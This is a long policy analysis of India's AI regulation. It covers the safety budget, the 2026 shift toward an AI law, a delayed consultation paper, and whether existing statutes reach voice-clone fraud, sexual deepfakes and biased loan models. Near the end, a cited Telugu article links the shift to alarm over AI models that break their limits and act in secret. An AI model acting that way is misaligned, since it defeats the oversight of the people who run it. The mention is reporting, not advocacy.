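| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | |

The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency as for safety. Comparing safety spending with computing is a little unfair, because processors are expensive and a good model test may need only a few researchers. Other bodies, such as the national computer emergency team, also do relevant work on their own budgets. Even so, ₹20.46 crore is only about ₹4 crore a year for the whole safety pillar, and the table has no separate line for the institute. The Cabinet approved the Mission's total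 in March 2024, nearly a year before Modi announced the institute.

So far, the pillar has mostly produced research projects. Its first open call drew more than 2,000 responses, from which it chose eight projects on subjects such as reducing bias, auditing algorithms and making models forget data. A second call drew 420 applications and led to five more projects, which the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. Three of those detect deepfakes, including a system from IIT Kharagpur for spotting cloned voices in real time. The other two measure gender bias in farming chatbots and test language models for security flaws. The call had also asked for watermarking and labelling tools, which much of the techno-legal approach depends on, but none of the five projects is such a tool.

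The total was still 13 approved projects the following summer, according to Ease My Prep, a site that summarises government releases for exam candidates. SuperKalam (2026), a similar site, covered the same release on 28 July. Approved projects may be years away from producing tools that a regulator can use. Because these projects came from open calls for outside teams, they are also weak evidence that the institute can test a frontier model itself. Better evidence, such as a published evaluation, is hard to find, so the guidelines may rely on technical advice that the institute cannot yet give.

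### What guidelines offer the industry

The minutes do not record what NASSCOM thought of a general AI law. MeitY's replies cite the trade association for a forecast that India's pool of AI workers would roughly double between 2022 and 2027. The industry was nevertheless close to the drafting, because Debjani Ghosh, NASSCOM's president until late 2024, sat on both the subcommittee behind the January draft and the committee that wrote the final text. The drafters therefore included someone who knew what NASSCOM wanted, though that doesn't show that NASSCOM got it.

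The guidelines have clear attractions for companies. They recommend that regulators avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", so a firm can usually launch a product without waiting for permission. They suggest rewarding firms that adopt voluntary safeguards with access to sandboxes and government certification. They also cite, somewhat favourably, the Reserve Bank committee's call for tolerance of first-time errors. An Indian company that sells software in Europe already has to follow the EU's AI Act, and voluntary rules at home spare it a second set of binding duties that might conflict with the first.

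Guidelines are less useful to a company that wants certainty. A start-up that needs to know whether its chatbot qualifies for safe harbour can't get a binding answer from them, and the promised master circular would only explain existing law. A cautious hospital or bank may put off buying an AI system until it knows who is liable for the system's mistakes. For these organisations, a short statute on liability could be worth its compliance costs.

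### The Home Ministry's more guarded answer

The Home Ministry sounded less confident than MeitY. When the committee asked whether existing laws were enough, the ministry replied that the legal framework was "gradually evolving to address the emerging challenges". It had just described how criminals use AI to clone voices, write phishing emails and build fake banking apps with very little effort.

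The phrase "gradually evolving" could by itself be ordinary official caution, and it is compatible with Krishnan's plan to strengthen existing laws. The two ministries differ more over the IT Act. MeitY defended it as a technology-neutral statute that needed, at most, some amendment. The Home Ministry listed it among the laws in use but expected the Digital India Act to replace it. That replacement would undermine the case against new legislation but not the argument for technology neutrality, since the new Act could keep the same neutral offences.

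## The IT minister's turn towards an AI law in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who heads MeitY, said India needed a regulatory framework for AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. Business Today quoted him in the headline of its report, *‘Time has come’* (2026). On 23 October he went further, saying a law was now needed because of AI's risks. Ten months earlier, the government had told Parliament that India did not need a single AI law across sectors.

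### Safety first, then a law

Vaishnaw made the first statement in New Delhi, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which is about AI. According to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), he said he would ask MeitY for a "regulation-focused consultation paper" and that safety was the most important point. Another major subject would be deepfakes, which he called a "nuisance" that could cause huge problems because their quality is improving quickly and people believe them. The paper would also cover cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills training and how to leave no section of society behind.

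This list is broad, and "safety" could mean several things. A rule to stop chatbots from encouraging a depressed teenager to hurt herself would be very different from a rule to stop a model from helping hackers break into a bank. Skills training hardly needs regulation, since the government can pay for it. The psychological harms are the most interesting item because they can occur when neither the chatbot's user nor its maker means any harm, so a law confined to misuse might not cover them.

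Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. His reported remarks could mean that companies should police themselves, as the AI Governance Guidelines already recommend, or that they should pay when their systems hurt people, as the stock market regulator requires of brokers. Self-policing needs no new law, but a general duty to pay would probably need an Act.

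He made the second statement at the NDTV World Summit, the news broadcaster's annual conference in Delhi. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him as saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" and that India should now come up with a law. He said the consultation paper would appear in the "coming weeks", a less specific timeline than he had given two weeks earlier.

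The second statement is more important because it uses the word "law" instead of "regulation." MeitY can regulate by issuing rules, as it did for deepfakes in February 2026, but it needs Parliament to pass a new law.

Vaishnaw still said little about what the law would contain. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI rapidly, but set out no duties for them. He wanted human oversight to extend across AI systems and their uses. He also urged the three or four leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. Such an agreement would help India with models built abroad, which its AI Safety Institute has no power to inspect, but India cannot secure one by passing a law.

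### A change that began in June

The government last clearly stated its old position on 19 December 2025. It told the Rajya Sabha, according to EconoTimes, that India could rely on existing laws and sector regulators and did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. It also acknowledged that AI could cause bias, exclusion and unfair results.

Vaishnaw had already abandoned that position in June, although EconoTimes dated the change to his October speech. He told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that he saw "a requirement for a new law". Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000, and he argued that AI had changed conditions greatly since then. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) carried the remarks on 10 June and added that he was discussing the matter with the industry.

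On 9 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's senior civil servant, said the government would hold discussions with different groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to the August edition of Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Yet in October Vaishnaw was still saying he would ask his department for a consultation paper. Either the drafting had not got far or MeitY had started on a text before deciding what to ask the public, and in either case a month was a short deadline.

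The December and October statements conflict less than they seem to. "At that stage" left room for a law later, and Vaishnaw had once told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law if there was enough consensus, as BestMediaInfo's *Govt open to AI regulation law, says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported. The government has changed its mind about whether India needs new AI legislation, but none of the reported remarks commits it to a comprehensive law, with one Act for every sector. Nadkarni's earlier *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, written in July 2026, suggested that the new provisions might become part of the long-running overhaul of the IT Act. In that case, India could get an AI law that deals mainly with online platforms and does not help the farmer who received a bad forecast.

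Meanwhile, ministers continued to defend the IT Act in Parliament. During the session that ran from 20 July to 13 August, an opposition member, Manish Tewari, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for safe harbour. According to Nadkarni, writing in August, Vaishnaw's junior minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that this depends on the service and what the AI system does in it, and that the Act is technology-neutral. A minister has to describe the law as it stands, so his answer does not contradict the plan for a new one. But it gave companies deciding whether to launch a chatbot almost no help with an uncertainty that the November guidelines had already identified.

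### The techno-legal approach

Vaishnaw has consistently held that law alone cannot govern AI. On 8 October he said India needed "a techno-legal solution", and Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted to bring stakeholders on board. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the consultation paper as the foundation of a techno-legal framework.

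He had said much the same at the NDTV summit a year earlier. "The world of AI cannot be regulated simply by passing a law," he said, according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025). Before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he contrasted India with the many parts of the world that believe "a law will ensure safety", Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reported. India's alternative was its AI Safety Institute. In January he took the argument to the World Economic Forum in Davos, speaking on a panel called "AI Power Play, No Referees", according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), an official release.

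In 2025 the minister used this argument to support having less law than Europe. In 2026 he used it while announcing a paper on regulation, so readers can infer little from it about how much law he wants. The claim is also hard to disagree with, since a country needs both seat belts and a law that makes people wear them. Even the EU's AI Act, which Indian ministers contrast with their own approach, relies on technical standards and requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

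The techno-legal approach is more useful as a description of how law and technology might work together. In January, Patel (2026) summarised it in *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* as pairing legislation with homegrown technical tools to create safeguards that courts would accept. For example, a woman might complain about a fake video of herself. The law would make it an offence to create the video and require a platform to remove it. A detection tool would establish that the video is fake, and a court could rely on its result as evidence.

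A tool for detecting fake videos has to be accurate enough for its intended use. If a detector wrongly flags one genuine video in a hundred, a platform that runs it on a million genuine videos will flag 10,000 of them as fake. That may be acceptable if a person checks each case before the platform acts, but not if removal is automatic. In a criminal trial, the defence will ask for the error rate on videos like the one in dispute, perhaps filmed on a cheap phone and compressed several times by a messaging app. Somebody has to measure and publish that rate. The law would also have to settle who may certify a detector and whether the accused can have another expert test the video.

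For years the government cited the need for technology as a reason to legislate slowly. The technology now seems to be developing more slowly than the law. The AI Safety Institute's 13 projects were still research in July, while MeitY took only a few months to turn its draft deepfake rules into binding ones. A consultation paper that took the techno-legal approach seriously would identify which legal duties must wait for a reliable tool. Parliament could first enact duties to keep records, report serious incidents or compensate victims, because these don't depend on detection tools.

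### The missing consultation paper

The consultation paper was due by about 8 November. On 6 December MeitY still had not published it and blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such weaknesses are serious for India, which runs much of its banking and welfare through phones. But the announcement can't explain why the paper was late in the first place, because the deadline had passed about four weeks earlier.

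MeitY's reason has some merit. A paper written in early October might have treated cybersecurity mainly as scams and phishing, and officials would be right to rewrite that chapter if models can now break some encryption. But a consultation paper is meant to gather views, so MeitY could publish the parts on deepfakes, liability and harm to users, which do not depend on the latest model, and issue a supplement on frontier systems later.

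The ministry had also told the parliamentary committee that AI changes too fast for governments to write rules. In October its minister treated growing risks as the reason to legislate, but in December the ministry treated new developments as a reason to wait. Models will probably advance again before any revised paper is ready, so the ministry will never publish one if it waits for them to stop changing.

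The delay does not show that Vaishnaw has dropped the law. His promise of deepfake regulations at the 2025 summit led to binding rules about four months later. However, the Digital India Act shows that a promised technology law can stay in preparation for years.

### How much the committee mattered

Neither a government reply to the 27th Report nor an action-taken report on it appears to be public. MeitY may still have met its deadline at the end of June, because a ministry sends its reply to the committee, and the public usually sees it only when the committee prints it in an action-taken report. The committee was still working on such reports in August 2026, when it produced one on fake news.

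MeitY's reply to the committee would be the best evidence of whether the committee influenced the government. The ministry was presumably drafting it in June, when Vaishnaw told a news agency that India needed a new law. He gave that interview ten weeks after the committee presented its report and about three weeks before the reply was due, which fits the idea that the recommendation made officials reconsider. It would have been awkward for MeitY to tell Parliament that existing laws were enough just after its minister had said they were not.

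Little else supports the idea. Vaishnaw does not mention the committee in the accounts by exchange4media, The New Indian Express and EconoTimes. His reported topics also do not include age restrictions, which the committee had requested in the same sentence as the law. In April, soon after the committee reported, the government set up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy across ministries, as Nadkarni noted in August. The group was set up under the government's own guidelines, not in response to the committee's recommendation.

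Vaishnaw had also begun asking for cybersecurity legislation before the committee reported. At the AI Impact Summit in February he said India needed "a new legal framework for cybersecurity", according to Deccan Herald's *Govt mulling to create new legal framework to handle cyber security challenges* (2026). By June, advanced models had made that concern more urgent. The Reserve Bank had given banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI. On 5 June one of its deputy governors said the central bank and a forum of regulators were occupied with models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos, which is known for finding security flaws. Nadkarni's July column described both these steps and the minister's interview, but did not say that one led to the other. The interview came within a week of the deputy governor's remarks, and this timing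 suggests a link at least as strongly as the fact that it followed the 27th Report.

Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper article whose title means "A law to control AI?", linked the October speech to worldwide alarm about AI models that break their limits and act in secret. It noted that the heads of AI companies were themselves calling for strict laws. Vaishnaw's insistence at the summit that AI must always stay under human control fits that explanation better than it fits a parliamentary report about fraud and deepfakes. EconoTimes observed that he did not say what had prompted the change.

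The committee probably had little influence on the minister's turn. It may have made the turn easier, since a minister who wants a law can point out that a committee led by his own party asked for one without dissent. A consultation on a new law would also satisfy the committee's request, and MeitY can say so in its reply even if it had other reasons for consulting.

### The new committee's agenda

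The committee that took office in the autumn has chosen 17 subjects for 2026–27, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026), a Press Trust of India report on the official bulletin of 28 October. The subjects include the regulation of synthetically generated information, and AI safety controls, ethical standards and guardrails for AI development. The list also includes social media, cybersecurity, semiconductors, data centres, quantum computing and electronic waste.

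The AI subjects cover more than the "misuse" in the 27th Report, because safety controls and guardrails concern how companies build AI systems as well as what criminals do with them. The committee could use these subjects to question MeitY about the consultation paper and to call the developers, researchers and victims its predecessor did not hear from. It may not get far, because the previous AI inquiry took nearly fifteen months and the new members have a one-year term for all 17 subjects.

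Parliament's finance committee, still chaired by Bhartruhari Mahtab of the BJP, has also chosen AI in the financial sector as one of its 46 subjects for the year, according to Prokerala's *Parliamentary panel on Finance selects 46 subjects* (2026). Its inquiry could test whether sector regulators can regulate AI without a comprehensive law.

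## Whether existing laws reach scams, deepfakes and biased decisions

India's existing laws make it a crime to cheat someone with a cloned voice. They cover most published sexual deepfakes, but not those that someone makes and keeps private. They do very little for a borrower rejected by a private lender's biased model. MeitY's claim in March 2026 that existing laws were enough is therefore strongest for deliberate crimes and weakest for harm that companies cause by accident.

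The offences come from the IT Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), the penal code that Parliament passed in 2023. The table gives the longest prison term for a first conviction.

| Provision | What it punishes | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| IT Act, s. 66C | Dishonest use of a person's electronic signature, password or other "unique identification feature" | 3 years |
| IT Act, s. 66D | Cheating by personation with a phone or computer | 3 years |
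| IT Act, s. 66E | Capturing or sharing an image of someone's private parts without consent | 3 years |
| IT Act, s. 67 | Publishing or transmitting obscene material | 3 years |
| IT Act, s. 67A | Publishing or transmitting sexually explicit material | 5 years |
| BNS, s. 308 | Extortion, in its basic form | 7 years |
| BNS, s. 318 | Cheating someone into handing over property | 7 years |
| BNS, s. 319 | Cheating by personation | 5 years |

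### A cloned voice and an emptied account

Suppose a retired teacher takes a call from someone who sounds exactly like his daughter. The caller says the police have arrested her and a lawyer needs ₹300,000 at once. A gang has cloned the daughter's voice from videos she posted online. The teacher makes two transfers to a mule account, which its owner has rented out for a small fee.

Section 66D fits this almost word for word. It applies to anyone who "cheats by personation" using a communication device or computer resource, according to the text in *Base de données sur la législation*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's collection of national laws. This wording supports MeitY's case much better than the ministry's own mistaken description of the section.

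The BNS allows a heavier sentence of up to seven years in prison for cheating someone out of property. If the caller threatens to hurt the daughter, the offence is extortion. A prosecutor can bring these charges together.

Section 66C is less certain to apply because it is unclear whether a voice is a "unique identification feature". A bank that verifies customers by voice treats it as one. But the section lists the phrase after signatures and passwords, so a defence lawyer would argue that it covers only things people use to prove who they are. The answer matters most to the daughter, because the gang copied her voice but took no money from her.

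The Home Ministry also pointed the committee to section 111 of the BNS, on organised crime, which carries five years to life in prison. That section requires more than one chargesheet (a formal accusation filed in court) in the previous ten years, so it is little use against a gang that the police have never caught.

A new offence of voice cloning would therefore add little. The teacher mainly wants his money back, and the law is weaker at recovering it. A criminal court can order a convicted fraudster to compensate him, but only if the police find the fraudster and there are assets left to take. He could sue the owner of the mule account, but that person has probably passed the money on. His bank can argue that he authorised both transfers.

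Another route is section 43A of the IT Act, which covers careless handling of sensitive data. It would entitle the teacher to compensation if a leak at his bank had given the gang his account details, but not if the gang needed only his phone number and his daughter's videos.

None of the statutes the ministries cited has a rule on who bears the loss when a criminal tricks a customer into authorising a payment. Such a rule would help the teacher more than creating a new criminal offence would, and it would not require an AI law. In October 2024 Britain's payments regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most such victims, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Sharing the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to check more carefully who opens its accounts.

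### A sexual deepfake of a private person

Suppose a man takes a colleague's holiday photograph from her social media page, uses an app to turn it into a video of her having sex, and posts it in an office group chat.

Section 67A covers the video, and section 67 would cover a fake nude, since neither requires the body to be real. The Home Ministry told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the police actively use the IT Act against deepfake pornography, and the wording of both sections allows this.

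Section 66E, which the ministry also listed, fits deepfakes poorly. It protects people who could reasonably expect to undress in private, or that the public would not see their private parts. That assumes an actual occasion when someone took or exposed a real image. In a deepfake the body belongs to somebody else or to nobody, so the defence can argue that the man never captured or shared an image of his colleague's private parts.

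The larger gap is that a man who makes the video for himself and shows it to nobody probably commits no offence under sections 67 and 67A or section 294 of the BNS. The first two punish people who publish or transmit material, and the third extends to someone who makes or keeps obscene material in order to sell or circulate it. Parliament wrote a broader rule for sexual images of children in section 67B of the IT Act, which punishes people who create, collect or download them, but it has not done the same for images of adults.

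Closing that gap by making private possession a crime would give the police a reason to search phones, and many people would object to a prison term for a picture that never left the maker's device. But files leak, and the woman depicted has no way to know whether this one will. A narrower amendment could punish making a realistic sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, and exclude drawings and obvious fantasy.

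Existing law covers a man who threatens to post a deepfake video of a woman. If he demands money, that is extortion. If he only wants to frighten her, section 351 of the BNS allows up to seven years in prison for certain grave threats, including, in its dated wording, a threat to "impute unchastity to a woman".

Obscenity is also the wrong test for this injury. A court asks whether the material is lascivious and likely to corrupt those who see it, but the woman's complaint is that she never agreed to it. She might lose her job and her marriage over a fake clip of her kissing her manager, even if the clip is not obscene. She could bring a defamation case, but she would then have to defend her reputation in open court. The Home Ministry also cited section 353 of the BNS as a rule against misinformation. That section covers statements that alarm the public, encourage crime or set communities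 against each other, so a lie about one woman's private life will rarely qualify.

The DPDP Act may not help her either. It does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public (Ministry of Law and Justice, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). The Act's example is a woman who posts personal data on social media while blogging her views. The man would rely on this exemption and on another for individuals who handle data for a "personal or domestic purpose".

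She has a decent answer to each. She made the holiday photograph public, but the sex video is new data about her that she never published. Posting it to the office is unlikely to count as domestic use. The exemption for public data also covers only what she published herself or what someone had a legal duty to publish, so it would not cover a photograph that a friend had posted. If she had shared the picture with 200 approved followers, a court would have to decide whether that made it public. Nobody can test these arguments until the relevant sections come into force in 2027.

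Her quickest remedy is to ask the platform to remove the video under the IT Rules. If that fails, she can go to a High Court. In April 2021 the Delhi High Court heard the case of a woman whose ordinary Facebook and Instagram photographs had turned up on a pornographic site. It held that posting even innocent photographs on such a site without her consent could be an offence under section 67. The pictures had kept reappearing despite the court's earlier orders, and it told the site to take them down and search engines to stop listing them anywhere in the world.

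Film stars and singers have obtained broader orders. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a list of defendants from using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, face or voice for gain, including through AI and deepfakes. Judges can grant such orders against people the claimant cannot yet identify, which is useful online. But the orders rest largely on the commercial value of a celebrity's identity. An office worker targeted by a deepfake video would have to rely on her right to privacy instead, and find a lawyer willing to take the case before the video spreads among people she knows.

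The government plans a partial fix for reposting. The Home Ministry told the committee about a planned centre called Surakshini, which would keep a bank of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of intimate images shared without consent. Platforms could then block a known image when someone tries to upload it again. This would not prevent the first upload of a new deepfake, because its hash would not yet be in the bank. When the committee asked how quickly social media companies respond to removal requests, the ministry described the procedure but gave no times.

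### A loan refused by a biased model

A woman who runs a tailoring shop applies for ₹200,000 through a private lender's app. The app's model rejects her within seconds, although she would have repaid the loan. The model was trained on past loans, most of which went to men with salaries, and it treats her uneven income and her neighbourhood as signs of risk.

Nobody has cheated her, so the criminal law gives her no remedy. The Home Ministry relied on the DPDP Act for cases like this. The ministry told the committee that the Act obliges AI developers and operators to provide "transparency in automated decision-making", and that its principles have "direct implications" for preventing algorithmic discrimination. The committee repeated both statements in its own observations.

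The Act contains no such transparency duty and does not ban discrimination. The nearest provision, section 8(3), requires an organisation to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person. That would help the tailor if the lender had confused her with somebody who defaulted, but all the entries about her are correct, and the fault lies in what the model infers from them.

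Her other rights under the Act have the same limit. She can ask for a summary of the data the lender holds and how the lender uses it, learn which other organisations received it, and have mistakes corrected, but she cannot demand to know why the model refused her or insist that a person look at the application.

These rights have exceptions. The government may exempt chosen start-ups from the accuracy duty and from requests for access, and those start-ups could include the young lending companies most likely to depend on a model. If the tailor had defaulted on an earlier loan, a lender checking her finances would also be exempt from most of the Act's duties.

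The rules made under the Act address the problem a little more directly. Organisations to which the government assigns heavier duties must check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. But the rights that the Act gives people are over their data, such as correction and erasure, and do not include a right to be considered fairly for a loan.

Legal protection against discrimination depends on who owns the lender. The Constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds such as religion, caste and sex, and this binds government-owned banks. The tailor could challenge a biased refusal by State Bank of India in a High Court, but she would need a statute to challenge one by a private lender. India has laws that restrict private discrimination against disabled people and transgender people, and a 1955 law against refusing services on the ground of untouchability.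 It has no general statute that stops a private lender from disadvantaging women or members of a religion.

The Reserve Bank's rules partly cover biased lending decisions. Its 2003 fair practices code told banks not to discriminate by sex, caste or religion when they lend, and to give rejected applicants reasons. This is good evidence for the government's view that sector regulators can deal with such harms. But a rejected applicant has limited means of enforcing the code, because the central bank's ombudsman scheme has excluded complaints about a lender's commercial judgement, and a lender will describe almost any refusal that way.

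She would also struggle to prove bias. She sees only her own refusal, but she would need data from thousands of applications to show whether women get fewer loans than men with similar incomes and repayment records. A model that never uses sex as an input may still produce this result through occupation or postcode. A lender that does not record its customers' caste or religion cannot easily check for bias against those groups. A useful law would require lenders to test results across groups, with some safe way to collect the data, because a ban on discrimination alone would leave her to prove the bias herself.

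The Finance Ministry told the committee that AI models in finance are hard to interpret and that many firms use similar ones. It was worried about the stability of the financial system. Similar models may also harm individual borrowers. If five lenders buy scores from models trained on much the same data, all five may refuse an applicant for the same bad reason.

The best argument for regulating cautiously comes from MeitY's evidence to the committee that AI credit scoring was giving small businesses and individuals easier access to credit. Loan officers can be prejudiced too, and their decisions leave fewer records. If the law let every rejected applicant challenge the model, lenders might avoid people with thin credit histories. Requiring a short statement of reasons and regular testing would cost less than giving everyone a full appeal, and it would catch the faults that affect most people.

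### A data protection law without a board

Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but most of it is not yet in force. MeitY is bringing it into force in three stages, on 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Regulatory Alert Enforcement of DPDP Act and Notification of DPDP Rules* (2025). The first stage brought in the definitions and the chapter that creates the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose fines.

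The November 2026 stage concerns consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place. Eligible firms can now apply to register, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The duties on companies, the rights of individuals and the penalties do not take effect until May 2027. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) gives the date as the 13th. The one-day difference probably arises because some lawyers count from 13 November 2025, which Taxmann's *India's DPDP Act and Rules 2025* gives as the date of the opening stage.

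The Board exists in law but has no members. MeitY invited applications for a chair and four members on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days, but it had not settled the appointments as of 14 November, a ministry official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Consent managers were applying to the Board despite the vacancies. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, described a growing body of case law that also refers people to the Board, which he called "absent in fact".

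The lack of a board does less damage before May 2027 than it will afterwards, because there are few duties for it to enforce yet. But the government has already had a year to appoint members, and they will need staff, procedures and a system for managing the backlog before complaints arrive.

The penalties are also smaller than the ministries implied. The Home Ministry told the committee that fines of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) apply to failing to prevent data breaches or to using data for unauthorised purposes. Under the Act's schedule, that maximum applies only to failing to take reasonable security safeguards. The schedule's catch-all entry, with a maximum of ₹50 crore, covers using data for a purpose the person never agreed to and would also cover a breach of the accuracy duty.

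| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹250 crore |
| Failing to report a data breach | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the rules on children's data | ₹200 crore |
| Breaking the extra duties on the heavier-duty class | ₹150 crore |
| Breaking most other provisions | ₹50 crore |

A fine of fifty crore rupees would still hurt most lenders, but the Board may fine an organisation only when it finds the breach "significant". The money goes to the government, and the Act gives the victim no compensation. She must complain first to the company and then to the Board, and section 39 bars civil courts from any matter the Board has power to decide. The Board can send the two sides to mediation, where the company might agree to pay her.

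When the Act's main duties begin, it will also delete section 43A of the IT Act, the provision that MeitY offered the committee as interim protection. A person whose bank leaks her data after that will have a stronger regulator to turn to, if the Board has members by then, but will no longer have a statutory claim to compensation for the bank's carelessness. An amendment of a few lines could restore that claim.

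### The makers of the tools

In all three cases somebody other than the wrongdoer built the software, and existing law places few duties on that person. Criminal law applies to a toolmaker who intentionally helps with a crime. A company that sells voice cloning to film dubbers does not intentionally help with a crime merely because a gang opens an account. The maker of an app advertised as able to undress women in photographs is more likely to be liable, since the app has few innocent uses.

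Section 67 might apply directly to such an app. If the app runs on the company's servers and sends the finished picture to the user, a prosecutor could argue that the company itself transmitted obscene material. That argument fails if the user downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, because the developer then transmits only software.

Civil law offers the victims less. India's consumer protection statute lets a consumer claim for a defective product, but the teacher and the colleague never bought the tool used to harm them. The DPDP Act makes the lender responsible for data that a vendor processes on its behalf, so the tailor would have no claim against the vendor. A voice-cloning firm that trains on videos people have posted of themselves can rely on the Act's exemption for public data.

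The courts have gone further for celebrities. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh an interim order against several parties, including services that offered to convert any voice into his. The court held that making such a tool available without a celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's rights. If judges extended that reasoning to ordinary people, the teacher's daughter could object to a service that cloned her voice. They would have to base that extension on privacy or dignity, since her voice has no market value.

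MeitY's rules on synthetically generated information require online services to label and remove content, but a label does not establish that the speaker agreed to the clone. As a simple safeguard, a cloning service can ask the speaker to read out a random sentence before copying the voice, which a scammer with only an old video cannot easily do. None of the provisions that the ministries listed for the committee requires this check. This gap is one of the stronger arguments for a statute, because a duty on a firm that is neither a platform nor a data handler needs a basis in an Act. Such a duty would not bind a criminal using free software from abroad, so it would make unauthorised cloning harder but would not end it.

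### Fraud figures and the shortage of police

Indians reported losing ₹22,495 crore (about ₹225 billion) to cyber fraud in 2025, in over 2.4 million complaints, according to Sharma's *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (2026). That was roughly the same as in 2024, when losses tripled to ₹22,846 crore from ₹7,465 crore in 2023, according to a government reply to the Lok Sabha reported in The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22,845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025).

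These totals do not separate fraud that used AI from fraud that did not. Counting AI fraud would be difficult because victims such as the teacher may never learn that the voice was a clone. Official statistics omit even much simpler categories. A Home Ministry minister told the Rajya Sabha in August 2026 that the National Crime Records Bureau does not keep specific figures on losses or solved cases for scams that use fake traffic fines, according to Outlook Money's *Cyber fraud Rs 11,158 crore saved across 3.28 million complaints*.

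The Home Ministry told the committee that fraudsters use deepfakes of eminent people to sell fake investments, so AI probably accounts for some of the losses, though any estimate of the share would be a guess. Total losses were flat in 2025, but this is only weak evidence against a surge in AI fraud, since better blocking by banks could have hidden one. The full ₹22,495 crore overstates the cost of AI misuse, perhaps by a great deal.

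The ₹8,189 crore in savings that Sharma set beside the 2025 loss had built up since 2021, according to NDTV's *Rs 8,189 Crore Saved From Being Stolen In Cyber Frauds From 2021-25*. Losses from 2023 to 2025 alone came to about ₹52,800 crore, so banks and police rescued at most 16 per cent of the money, not the more than a third that Sharma's comparison would suggest. "Saved" means that a bank stopped the money before the fraudsters could move it, and the victim may still have to wait to get it back.

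The system is improving without a new law. Banks and police had saved a total of ₹11,158 crore by June 2026, according to Outlook Money, nearly ₹3,000 crore of it in the previous six months. A shared registry of suspects also lets banks refuse transactions before anyone complains. By December 2025 banks had added 2.47 million mule accounts to it, the news site ThePrint reported, roughly one for every complaint made that year.

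The police have less capacity than the banks. India has 459 dedicated cybercrime police stations, up from 169 in 2020, according to ThePrint. If the 2025 complaints were divided equally among them, each would get more than 5,200 cases a year, or 14 a day. Ordinary stations handle some of these cases, but many involve a mule account in one state, a SIM card from another and a caller abroad. To deal with this, the Home Ministry brings banks and police together at a national centre, but as of June 2025 only 12 law enforcement agencies had staff there.

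The amount of money saved also doesn't show how many fraudsters go to prison. The government's reporting system follows a complaint through to the police case and the chargesheet, so the Home Ministry should be able to publish how many complaints get that far and how many end in conviction. Those two numbers for 2025 and 2026 would be more useful than another estimate of total losses, because longer sentences in an AI Act would change very little if few cases reach court.

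The three cases need different remedies, and only some of them require Parliament.

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody commits an offence by making a sexual deepfake of an adult for private use | Amend the IT Act or the BNS |
| The law on sexual images tests obscenity instead of consent | Amend the IT Act or the BNS |
| Toolmakers have no duty to check that a speaker or subject agreed | A new statutory duty |
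| A rejected borrower has no clear way to contest a private lender's model | Reserve Bank rules, or a statute covering lenders and other sectors |
| The DPDP Act removes the right to compensation for careless handling of data | Amend the DPDP Act |
| The Data Protection Board has no members | Appoint them |
| Stolen money leaves the account before a bank can freeze it | Faster reporting, and rules that make banks share the loss |
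| Cybercrime police have too many cases | More trained investigators |

Most of the legal remedies would amend existing laws, which favours the approach MeitY officials took in late 2025 over a comprehensive AI law. The duty on toolmakers and the testing of automated decisions are harder to fit into existing statutes because they apply across sectors and concern how companies build and use AI.

Bad law and weak enforcement are not always separate problems. Section 78 of the IT Act allows only police officers ranked inspector or above to investigate offences under the Act. The rule made sense when cybercrime was rare and most constables had never used a computer. With 2.4 million complaints a year, cases now wait for senior officers, and hiring more junior staff will not fix the delay unless Parliament changes the section.

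## Whether labelling and takedown rules can stand in for a statute

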